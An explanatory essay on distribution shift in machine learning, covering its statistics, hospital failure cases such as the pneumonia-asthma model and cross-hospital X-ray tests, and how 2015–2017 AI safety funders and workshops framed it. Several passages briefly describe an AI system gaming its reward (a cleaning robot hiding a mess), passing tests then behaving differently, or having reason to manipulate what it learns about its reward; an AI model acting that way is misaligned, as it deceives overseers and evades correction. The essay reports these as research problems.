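# How failures of deployed machine learning were used to argue for distribution-shift research, and whether that joined reliability work to AI alignment

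## What distribution shift is and why two research communities cared about it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data it receives in use. For example, a model that estimates patients' risk of disease is trained on records from a particular hospital and period. The model's predictions may get worse if that hospital buys new scanners, or if a second hospital with older patients installs it. Medical writers often call this dataset shift.

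From about 2015, researchers pointed to failures of this kind, many of them in hospitals, to persuade colleagues and funders that the problem deserved study. They usually made a near-term case, citing harms that existing systems were causing and leaving out any danger from much more capable AI. But people who worried about that danger were also interested in distribution shift. The same failures could therefore support both research on making deployed models reliable and research on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It is much less clear whether the near-term case brought the two kinds of research together or let them develop separately.

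### Covariate, label and concept shift

A predictive model takes inputs *x* (age, laboratory results, the pixels of an X-ray) and estimates an outcome *y* (disease or no disease). The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a volume of 2009, define the problem as a change in this joint distribution between training and testing. With P for the training data and Q for the data in use:

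P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y)

The problem has no solution when it is defined that broadly. *Dataset Shift*, Kellis's lecture for an MIT course on machine learning in healthcare, describes the worst case, in which every diagnosis flips to its opposite at the new hospital and no one could have predicted this from the old data. To do better, a researcher has to assume that something stays the same. The joint distribution factors as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y), where the bar means "given", and the standard types of shift are defined by which factor changes.

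**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x) ≠ Q(x), that leaves the relationship between inputs and outputs the same, P(y | x) = Q(y | x). In the opening chapter of the 2009 volume, Amos Storkey imagines a model that uses a person's smoking habits to predict whether they will develop lung cancer within five years. A ban on smoking in public places changes how many people smoke heavily but not the risk for someone with given habits, so a model that has learned the true relationship does not need to be changed.

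Real models are often too simple to learn the true relationship everywhere, and covariate shift then makes their predictions worse. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, predicted which participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database, were smokers. They trained models on 90,000 people and tested them on 9,000 others, and the models did worse when the two groups differed in age. Giving extra weight to the training examples most typical of the test population helped a simple linear model but made a more flexible model worse. Weighting also cannot add a group, such as women, that is missing from the training data.

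**Label shift** is a change in how common each outcome is, where P(y) ≠ Q(y) but P(x | y) = Q(x | y). For example, a disease becomes rarer but looks the same in the people who have it.

**Concept shift** is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, written P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). Kellis gives the example of a new treatment that improves patients' prospects. A model trained on earlier patients will underestimate the prospects of new patients with matching records until someone retrains it.

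Real cases mix these types. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied 239,246 admissions to one American hospital between 2008 and 2019, during which it switched from one international system of diagnosis codes to its successor. They trained a separate model on each year's data to predict deaths in hospital, then tested every model on every year. Models generally did best on years from the same side of the switch as their training data. The share of patients who died held steady, which rules out label shift, but the frequency of many codes changed and so did their relationship to death. Much of this was a change in how diagnoses were recorded. The anonymised records can misdate an admission by a year, which may make the break look sharper than it was.

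### One alarm at two levels of prevalence

Label shift can cause harm even though the disease itself has not changed. Suppose an alarm for a dangerous infection has 80% sensitivity, meaning it goes off for 80 of every 100 infected patients, and 90% specificity, meaning it stays silent for 90 of every 100 uninfected patients.

At a hospital where 10% of patients have the infection, 1,000 patients include 100 infected people, and the alarm catches 80 of them. It also goes off for 90 of the 900 others. That makes 170 alerts, of which 80, or about 47%, are correct. Now install the alarm where prevalence is 2%. Among 1,000 patients it catches 16 of the 20 infected people and goes off for 98 of the 980 others, so 16 alerts in 114 are correct, about 14%. In general:

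share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The model is identical in both places. At the first hospital, nearly half of the alerts are real. At the second, only one in seven is, and staff may reasonably start to ignore them. Dockès and colleagues note that if the new prevalence is known, Bayes' rule can correct the model's stated probabilities without retraining. An alert at the second hospital would then correctly report a 14% chance of infection, but the model would be no better at telling infected patients from the rest.

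The most common measure of performance in this literature, the AUC (area under the curve), would miss the problem. It is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it always compares one sick patient with one healthy one, it doesn't depend on prevalence. The alarm above has an AUC of 0.85 at both hospitals, counting ties as half. A model can therefore keep its published AUC while its alerts become nearly useless. If a model's AUC does fall at a new hospital by more than chance would explain, a change in prevalence alone cannot be the reason.

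### External validation and shortcuts

Developers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they set aside before training. This detects a model that has memorised its training examples, but it cannot detect distribution shift, because the training and test data come from the same distribution. External validation means testing the model on data from a different place or time than the data used to build it.

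Testing on a separate dataset is much better, though Dockès and colleagues call it "no silver bullet", since separate datasets can share a bias. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will be scarce in every study. Selection can also hide problems, as in the paper's example of a 2017 competition, with a million-dollar prize, to predict from chest scans who would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The scans came from smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. In a general hospital, a model might mistake a disease absent from its training data for cancer. Dockès and colleagues think the winning entry was most likely not ready for use.

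Some failures have a more specific cause, which researchers call a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a developer pools X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats far more pneumonia and uses machines that print a distinctive mark in the corner of the image. In the pooled data the mark predicts pneumonia, and it may be easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung. Training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, so the model can learn to rely on the mark. A test set drawn at random from the same data also contains the mark, so the model scores very well. At a third hospital the mark is missing, and the model loses whatever accuracy depended on it.

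*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, suggests that such cases can be read as training working too well. On this reading, training may use any pattern that separates the classes, whether or not people notice it, and people are responsible if their test did not imply the behaviour they wanted. Kellis describes the natural remedy of learning only from features whose relationship to the outcome holds across hospitals. This makes the model somewhat less accurate at the hospital where it was trained, and someone still has to identify those features. Shortcuts also interest alignment researchers because they may resemble goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

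### A problem older than AI safety research

This theory came from economics, statistics and machine learning, not from people worried about advanced AI. Storkey traces one branch to the economist James Heckman, who in 1974 proposed a way to correct for samples in which inclusion depends on the outcome under study. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed covariate shift in 2000 and proposed weighting training examples by how typical they are of the test data. A 2006 workshop at a leading machine learning conference led to the book that Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues edited.

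The motives in that book were practical. The editors open with a spam filter that took years to build and may no longer recognise current spam. Storkey adds a camera company that wants to sell its recognition software for other makers' cameras, and a network security product that was trained on four-year-old data. The editors complained that machine learning researchers had, until recently, given the subject little attention. Distribution shift already had definitions, algorithms and a textbook when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put it on a safety agenda in 2016.

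### Adversarial examples and the turn to realistic failures

Reliability researchers want deployed models to work as expected, whatever they think about long-term risk. Alignment researchers worry about what goals capable systems will pursue, including systems that behave well in every test but differently afterwards. The word "safety" is used for both concerns, which causes some confusion. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, presents AI safety to policymakers as making machine learning far more reliable in critical uses. When OpenAI wrote about adversarial examples in 2017, it said AI safety is usually concerned with making agents "significantly more intelligent than human beings" act as their designers intended.

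Both communities studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a model. Goodfellow (2018) dates the interest to about 2013, because before then models made so many ordinary mistakes that contrived ones were no surprise. Once models could match people on some image tasks, it was startling that a change too small to see could make one misread a picture. Security-minded researchers saw a threat to deployed products, while OpenAI saw "some traction on AI safety", since even simple systems were behaving in ways nobody intended. A large literature on defences followed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that most of it addressed "toy games". Well over fifty papers assumed an attacker who must start from a random image and change it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a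 real system where an attacker would face that limit and could not find a compelling one. For example, a vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and the car has to cope with fallen signs anyway because wind also knocks them down.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for images of handwritten digits, which withstood tiny changes. Its accuracy fell to zero when they altered the background freely but left the digit legible, and drawing a line at random across the image typically caused an error within six tries. They recommended testing defences against kinds of change not used in training, which amounts to testing under distribution shift. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed, since he thought studying tiny changes could still be useful basic research.

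Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave a mathematical reason for the broader view. Treat a small colour photograph as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value, and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each. If a linear classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, its nearest error lies at distance

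d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

from the original, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is about 0.23, whereas a typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 away. An occasional failure on visibly noisy pictures therefore implies a failure more than twenty times closer, for anyone who goes looking. Neural networks are not linear, but those that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the same relationship. On this account adversarial examples are roughly what one should expect from models that cope imperfectly with shifted data. They urged people working on attacks and people working on ordinary image corruption to collaborate more closely.

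That would connect two branches of robustness research but would still fall short of connecting either to alignment. Heavy mainstream interest in robustness could even push alignment researchers toward other work. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research group FAR AI, argues for alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable models, partly because robustness to attack had already received so much attention with only modest progress. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a computer security researcher presented the field to an alignment audience as a cautionary tale.

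### Who cites the failures, and for what

Dockès and colleagues warn that a model that looks for cancer in photographs of moles may miss malignant moles on skin tones that are scarce in its training data. Clinicians and applied researchers see this as a defect to find and fix before it harms patients, by collecting more varied images and checking the results for each group of patients. Critics of harmful or non-working AI can cite the same defect as evidence of discrimination, or as a reason to keep the product out of clinics. People worried about long-term risk also care about the missed cancers, but they focus on how a system passed its tests and then failed in conditions the tests did not cover. A much more capable system might fail in the same way and do far more harm.

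One person can hold all these views, and Dockès and colleagues treat fairness and accuracy under shift as closely linked. The groups still need separating, because using the same example is poor evidence that people share a concern. A doctor who reports a failed model is not endorsing any view about human extinction. Researchers' stated motives don't settle what concerns them either. One suggestion in the discussion of *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a LessWrong post on why adversarial examples matter, is that researchers may see such examples as a pure research puzzle but present them as a practical danger because they think acceptance depends on it. If that is common, an opening paragraph about hospitals is little help in working out why researchers did the work.

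## Safety researchers present distribution shift as an engineering problem, 2015–2017

The reasons for some early projects are easier to establish because their funders published them. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk, also contributed. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, which explains that contribution, describes FLI's request for proposals as the first to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on AI safety. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reports that the first round awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers. Open Philanthropy later judged that the programme had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what safety work they might do,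 and had made such work look more legitimate. Distribution shift was suited to drawing in these researchers because the machine learning field already recognised it as a problem.

### Percy Liang's project on predictable AI

One grant, of $255,160, went to Percy Liang, a machine learning researcher at Stanford. The Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* lists three obstacles to safe deployment in its summary. First, learning algorithms fit the outputs they can observe, so a self-driving system might pass its tests without capturing the human values behind the desired outputs. Second, designers prepare a system for a single set of conditions, so a car that usually drives well could still drive arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster. Third, most systems cannot detect when their assumptions have failed, so they keep making predictions.

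Liang proposed to train models for the worst case in a whole family of distributions:

choose θ to minimise the maximum, over every Q in F, of the expected loss under Q

θ stands for the model's parameters and F for the family the designers want to cover. The project would also develop ways to infer the hidden process behind the data, and tests that run while a system operates and trigger a fallback when an assumption fails. The abstract gives changing user preferences and blacked-out sensors as examples of shift, and does not mention superintelligence or human extinction.

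Liang was more direct with an audience that already cared about those dangers. In *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, slides for an FLI workshop, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016) begin with the same mismatch between training and test data and then connect it to "Long-term risks of AI: unknown unknowns". They also explain why a low average error rate may not be enough. A model might err on only 1% of inputs, but an agent searching for high-scoring actions, or an attacker searching for weaknesses, could steer towards that 1%. This is probably the best argument in the slides for treating shift as a long-term problem, because it implies that more capable agents could make rare errors matter more.

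The early results were modest. Liang and colleagues built a program that turns questions such as "What is the population of Texas?" into a formal language. In principle, it answers only if every mapping from questions to that language that fits its training data gives the same answer, and otherwise replies "don't know". Checking every mapping would be too slow, so it picks two at random and compares their answers. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, reports that the program's answers are guaranteed correct under the method's modelling assumptions, and that it worked on a standard set of questions about American geography. One assumption is that some mapping makes no errors, which would rarely hold for noisy medical records. In Marquart (2018), in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, Liang considers someone asking a system how many painkillers to take, and prefers "I don't know" to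 a dangerous guess.

### Ordinary and extraordinary engineering

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student who worked with Liang, argued to other AI researchers that AI deserves as much safety engineering as a bridge, and that machine learning did not meet this standard. For example, Daumé and Marcu had found that a program for labelling names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked much the same. Steinhardt expected few machine learning researchers to dispute that such problems existed, but thought they were doing very little about them compared with their work on new capabilities.

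Steinhardt then tentatively argued that highly capable AI would need precautions beyond ordinary engineering. One reason was that an AI that learns a false fact may notice when its predictions fail, but an AI that learns the wrong values might never encounter evidence that they are wrong. If that is right, better handling of distribution shift could correct an AI's mistakes about the world and still leave it with the wrong values.

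Steinhardt discussed fragility under distribution shift in the part of the essay about ordinary engineering. The essay's list of research for reducing long-term risk includes value learning (getting a system to infer what people want), learning from indirect evidence, formal verification, transparency and strategic planning, but not distribution shift as a separate item. The two kinds of research overlap somewhat, because Steinhardt wanted guarantees for learning from indirect evidence and Liang's grant proposed to work on something similar. But the essay makes a stronger case for doing both than for expecting one to accomplish the other.

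### Dietterich and Horvitz ask for attention to present systems

Other senior researchers wanted the field to concentrate on systems already in use or close to it. In January 2015, Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Horvitz, a former president, wrote in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that it was natural for new technologies to generate new anxieties. A LessWrong post, now titled *(misleading title removed)*, described their article as downplaying existential risk.

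That description does not fit *Rise of Concerns About AI*, the longer version they published in Communications of the ACM in October. They urged computer scientists to "focus intensively" on near-term risks: software errors, cyberattacks, systems that take instructions too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and economic disruption. But they also wanted researchers to keep studying how people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if the risk was very small and far in the future. They disagreed with people like Steinhardt mostly about emphasis.

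Dietterich, Horvitz and Liang hardly disagreed about distribution shift. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted cars and home robots to perform well on surprising inputs, and suggested a monitoring process that would intervene if a system's behaviour departed from the designer's intentions. Liang's proposal for tests and fallbacks was much the same. In Communications of the ACM's accompanying video, Dietterich imagined a medical recommendation system being used for a patient with a new disease, and described robustness to "unknown unknowns" as the big challenge. Liang's slides used the same phrase for the long-term risks of AI. Dietterich and Liang could therefore support the same research without agreeing about how dangerous AI would become.

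### The "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" workshops

Dietterich, Liang and Steinhardt organised a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York in June 2016. Their co-organisers included Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the dangers of AI far more capable than people. Steinhardt (2016) asked in the call for papers, *CfP*, how anyone can be confident that a system with a good record will keep performing well on novel inputs. *CfP* cited self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as the reasons to care. It also mentioned keeping AI "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoes the wording of FLI's grant programme, but it did not specify any long-run dangers.

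According to Kumar, participants discussed topics as varied as estimating cause and effect from medical data, defending classifiers against attack, training agents to avoid risk, and hiring a "red team" to corrupt a system's data. Liang thought a research community was "coalescing nicely" around such questions.

A second workshop followed in December at NIPS (now NeurIPS), another leading machine learning conference. Steinhardt's second call for papers (2016), also titled *CfP*, kept the examples of cars and surgical assistants but listed value learning alongside robustness. Its topics included how a system should act when it is unsure of its own values, and whether designers can ensure that it reflects its users' values. Steinhardt thanked Open Philanthropy, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence for their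 support.

NeurIPS's official abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, covers robustness, awareness, adaptation and monitoring, but not value learning. The workshop returned to ICML in August 2017. In *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning*, Weller asked for work on value alignment and on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend. ICML's official abstract, also titled *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, similarly omits both topics.

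Someone who read only the conference programme would have seen a workshop about reliability. This is weak evidence that the organisers were concealing anything, because abstracts are shorter than calls for papers and the organisers sent the fuller versions to public mailing lists for machine learning researchers.

CSER emphasised safety when it described the NIPS workshop, although the call had used the word only once, about cars and surgical assistants. It said such events "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers a place to publish, and it counted 29 papers in AI safety. CSER's description has some support. Krakovna (2016), an FLI researcher, reported in a review of the conference, *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, that the workshop "also covered long-term problems", whereas two other events there dealt with near-term safety. One workshop paper was about whether robots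 should have off switches. Another was about an agent that learns what its reward is while trying to maximise it, and so has a reason to manipulate what it learns. A third proposed giving agents an "intrinsic fear" of states that tend to precede a catastrophe, because agents can forget old disasters and repeat them.

People interested in alignment and people interested in reliability both attended the reliability workshop, and some of the work there was about goals as well as accuracy. It is less clear whether anyone changed what they worked on as a result. Researchers who studied medical data also had their own workshop, "Machine Learning for Health", which had no organisers in common with the reliability workshop, according to the workshop book for NIPS (2016).

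### What "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed

This group's fullest technical statement, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), appeared in June 2016, two days before the first workshop. Steinhardt was a co-author. The paper discusses accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and covers five problems, using a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases, or cover up a mess to earn its reward for a clean room. In those cases the designers have specified the wrong objective. The paper puts distribution shift in a separate category, where the objective is right but the system learns badly from poor or insufficient data. For example, a robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets.

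The section on shift assumes plenty of labelled training data and few or no labels from the setting where the system will operate. Its two aims are for the system to often perform well in the new setting and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. To show why the second aim matters, Amodei and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for a human to check.

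**Importance weighting.** The first method is the weighting of training examples that Shimodaira had proposed in 2000. Under covariate shift, with P for the training data and Q for the data in use,

expected loss in use = average over the training distribution of [Q(x) / P(x)] × loss

Suppose 1% of training patients are over 80, but half the patients at a new hospital are. Each older training patient gets a weight of 50, and each younger one a weight of about 0.5. In a training set of 1,000, about ten people then represent half of the new hospital's patients, so one or two unusual cases among them can change the estimate substantially.

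The trouble grows very quickly with the size of the shift. If P and Q are bell curves of equal width whose centres lie *d* standard deviations apart, the variance of the weights is

e^(d²) − 1

That is about 1.7 when *d* is 1, 54 when it is 2 and 8,100 when it is 3. If Q is much wider than P, the variance can be infinite. Weighting therefore works best for small shifts, which are usually the least worrying.

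Weighting also assumes that the shift is purely covariate. Testing that assumption requires outcomes from the new setting, where few or none are available. The weights could match the new patients' ages perfectly and still miss a concept shift, such as the effect of a new treatment. Amodei and colleagues consider relying on this assumption especially bad for safety, since a system could fail without anyone noticing.

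Some other assumptions are easier to test. Under label shift, for instance, the new inputs must be a mixture of the old sick patients and the old healthy ones, in some proportion. If no proportion fits the new inputs, the assumption is false, and researchers can find this out without diagnosing any of the new patients. But this approach requires a model of the inputs, and it can perform very badly when that model is wrong.

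A sufficiently flexible model might learn the true relationship and so need no weights, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could count on this. Even if the candidates included every computer program, finite data could only help choose among programs up to a certain length, and the true one might be longer.

They were more hopeful about methods economists had developed that leave part of the model unspecified. Suppose the outcome is y = w·x + v, where v is noise that averages zero for every x. That assumption about the noise alone is enough to identify the weights w, and the same w stays best if the distribution of inputs changes. It was unclear whether such methods could handle problems as complicated as those machine learning now does.

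**Estimating errors without labels.** Surprisingly, it is sometimes possible to measure a system's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. Steinhardt and Liang worked on this under the FLI grant. A simplified version shows how it works. Three classifiers each diagnose the same patients from different evidence. Assume that their errors are independent once the true diagnosis is fixed, that each is equally accurate on sick and healthy patients, and that each does better than guessing. Let b₁ be twice the first classifier's accuracy minus one, and let c₁₂ be twice the rate at which the first and second agree, minus one. Then c₁₂ = b₁b₂, the other pairs follow the same rule, and

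b₁ = √(c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃)

If the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of patients, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. That gives b₁ = 0.8, so the first classifier is right 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues also use three-way agreement, which extends the idea to more than two possible labels.

In principle this can work even when the new data look nothing like the old, since the method only has to show that the error is large. Its weak point is its assumption of independence. If all three classifiers rely on the same shortcut, they will give the same wrong answers, and the method will greatly overestimate their accuracy.

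A system that recognises unfamiliar conditions still has to respond to them. It could ask a person, but it may be unclear what to ask, and a car about to crash has no time to wait for an answer. It could switch to a cautious fallback, but Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that had combined such fallbacks with methods for detecting shift. An agent that can act has other options, such as moving closer to someone it cannot hear or trying a risky chemical reaction in a controlled environment first. They considered such options mostly unexplored.

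They also suggested training on several distributions at once, a method one of them had found useful in speech recognition. They proposed measuring progress by whether a speech system trained on a standard dataset could reliably estimate its own accuracy on noisy and accented speech. Systems at the time did badly on such speech and were usually overconfident. Steinhardt and another co-author, John Schulman, later returned to robustness in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021).

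### Why the paper avoided extreme scenarios

"Concrete Problems" said in its introduction that public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on extreme cases, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified goal. Amodei and colleagues thought accidents could be discussed productively without such cases, and that using them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah made the same complaint about earlier work and wanted to ground the subject in real machine learning research.

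They were open about their interest in the long term. The paper cites work on superintelligence, says its approach should be useful against both short-term and long-term risks, and credits informal writing by Steinhardt and by Paul Christiano, a co-author, as an inspiration. An FLI grant had supported Christiano's work on the paper. In Conn's *Transcript* (2016), an FLI interview, Dario Amodei said he had found Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about smarter-than-human AI thought-provoking. But he thought researchers studying machine learning failures should, for now, keep to the kinds of system people had already built.

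The framing also suited the audience. Ariel Conn, the interviewer, had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. When they described their own work, they talked about control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought mattered for advanced AI as well. In a post that the Future of Life Institute (2018) republished, Viktoriya Krakovna similarly called the choice between immediate and long-term safety a false dichotomy. These are good reasons for researchers working on immediate and long-term safety to cooperate, but they don't establish that solving one group's problem would solve the other's, since a word like "control" can refer to either problem.

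Most of the failures in this literature were hypothetical. "Concrete Problems" described a misdiagnosis that had not happened and an imagined agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly believes a region is short of electricity. Amodei and his co-authors had experience of speech systems failing, and in the interview he also mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. The Future of Life Institute's *Making Deep Learning More Robust* cites a Tesla crash of May 2016 involving a brightly lit truck, which it calls an adversarial example, although no one had altered the truck to fool the car. These cases made it plausible that models could fail badly in unfamiliar conditions, but "Concrete Problems" offered no evidence that would settle whether hospitals had the problem.

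### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Liang

In May 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded Stanford $1,337,600 over four years for research by Percy Liang and three graduate students. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, so its long-term purpose was explicit. Open Philanthropy wanted to train younger researchers, make technical progress and help establish AI safety as a field.

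Liang planned to choose from four topics: defending models against attack, verifying that a system's code does what it should, getting models to indicate when they are uncertain, and using ordinary language to give systems goals. The first three would have fitted easily into a reliability programme. The fourth is closer to alignment because it concerns how people convey what they want. Liang expected to spend about a fifth of his research time on the agenda.

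Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches were most promising, and its two technical advisers disagreed with each other about parts of the proposal. It chose to leave the agenda open and continue the discussion. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI risk programme, had already changed his mind once about a line of work after Liang argued for it. Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that it was highly confident Liang shared its "interests and values", so the disagreement seems to have been about methods.

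In 2017, Liang thought the general principles from the grant's work were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though this would be much harder to evaluate than progress on the topics themselves. He also thought the work would clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning related to those risks, which was still partly unsettled, and that this might bring more and better researchers to work on them.

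Open Philanthropy planned to judge the results by the quality of the research and by how well the programme brought students into the field. It thought the most likely reason not to renew the grant would be that Liang decided alignment research did not suit him or his students. It did renew the grant, recommending a further $1.5 million over three years.

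## Failures in hospitals, clinics and wildlife cameras before the pandemic, 2015–2019

The misdiagnosed patient in "Concrete Problems" was hypothetical. In the same few years, researchers in medicine and ecology reported mistakes that real models had made on real data, and these became common examples of distribution shift. Later writers often presented them as failures of deployed AI.

Of five prominent cases from these years, only an eye-screening system in Thailand was in live use, with people relying on it when it failed. The other failures were found in retrospective tests, in which researchers run a model on stored records whose answers they already know, and nobody's treatment depends on the output. These tests are often better controlled than anything possible in a busy clinic, but they show only that a model could cause harm, not that it has.

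### Asthma as a sign of low risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the oldest case, a large project from the mid-1990s. It aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum.

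The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records only because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care and 25% die when sent home. A model trained on the records will predict 5%, which is correct as long as doctors keep sending asthmatics to intensive care. If a hospital relies on that prediction to send them home, a quarter of them will die. Using the model changes the treatment and therefore the relationship between asthma and death, which is a concept shift. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because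 doctors treated those patients the same way. Neither would external validation at other hospitals that treat asthmatics this way.

The project's members decided that the neural networks were too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. The regression model had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks too, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy made pneumonia less dangerous.

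The error therefore harmed no one, and nobody directly observed a neural network making it. Caruana and colleagues wrote that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma rule, because a simpler method had learned it. Two years later, in his slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) wrote "probably" instead.

The 2015 paper's own remedy is a model that experts can read and edit. It computes a patient's risk as a sum of separate terms:

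log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ sets the average risk, each fⱼ is a graph showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers it, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. A doctor who sees that the graph for asthma slopes the wrong way can redraw it. Caruana and colleagues trained this model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a popular method that is harder to interpret. It too predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, as well as for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

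Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here, but each patient had only 46 features, most of which mean something to a doctor, unlike single pixels in an X-ray.

They were cautious because of the medical principle of doing no harm. Eric Horvitz, who was urging computer scientists that year to focus on near-term risks, helped with the paper's second dataset, on hospital readmissions. Whether the pneumonia model was wrong depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unedited version is a good model for a health insurer, which needs to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before it guides treatment.

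### One pneumonia model, three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that they knew of no earlier study testing whether neural networks for reading X-rays worked outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

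They trained one network on NIH films, another on Mount Sinai films and a third on both, and held back a fifth of the patients at each hospital for testing. The Indiana films served only as an external test. The AUCs were:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
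| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between a network's score on data like its training data and its score on data from elsewhere. In three, the external score was lower by more than chance would explain. The network trained on NIH data did worse on Mount Sinai data, the one trained on Mount Sinai data did worse on NIH data, and the one trained on both did worse on Indiana data. The two single-hospital networks also scored a little lower on the Indiana data, but those drops could have been due to chance. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

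The network trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled films (see table), far better than on films from either hospital alone. It could get the higher score by recognising which hospital a film came from.

### How far the hospital alone can get

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 films, and 34% of A's films and 1% of B's show pneumonia. Hospital A then contributes 340 films with pneumonia and 660 without, and hospital B 10 with and 990 without. Suppose also that a model ignores the lungs and ranks every film from A as more likely to show pneumonia than every film from B.

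The AUC compares every sick patient with every healthy one, which makes 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 pairs. In 336,600 of them the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 234,300 both patients are from the same hospital, which is a tie and counts as half. In the other 6,600 the sick patient is from B and the healthy one from A, and the model gets them backwards. So

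AUC = (336,600 + ½ × 234,300) / 577,500 ≈ 0.79

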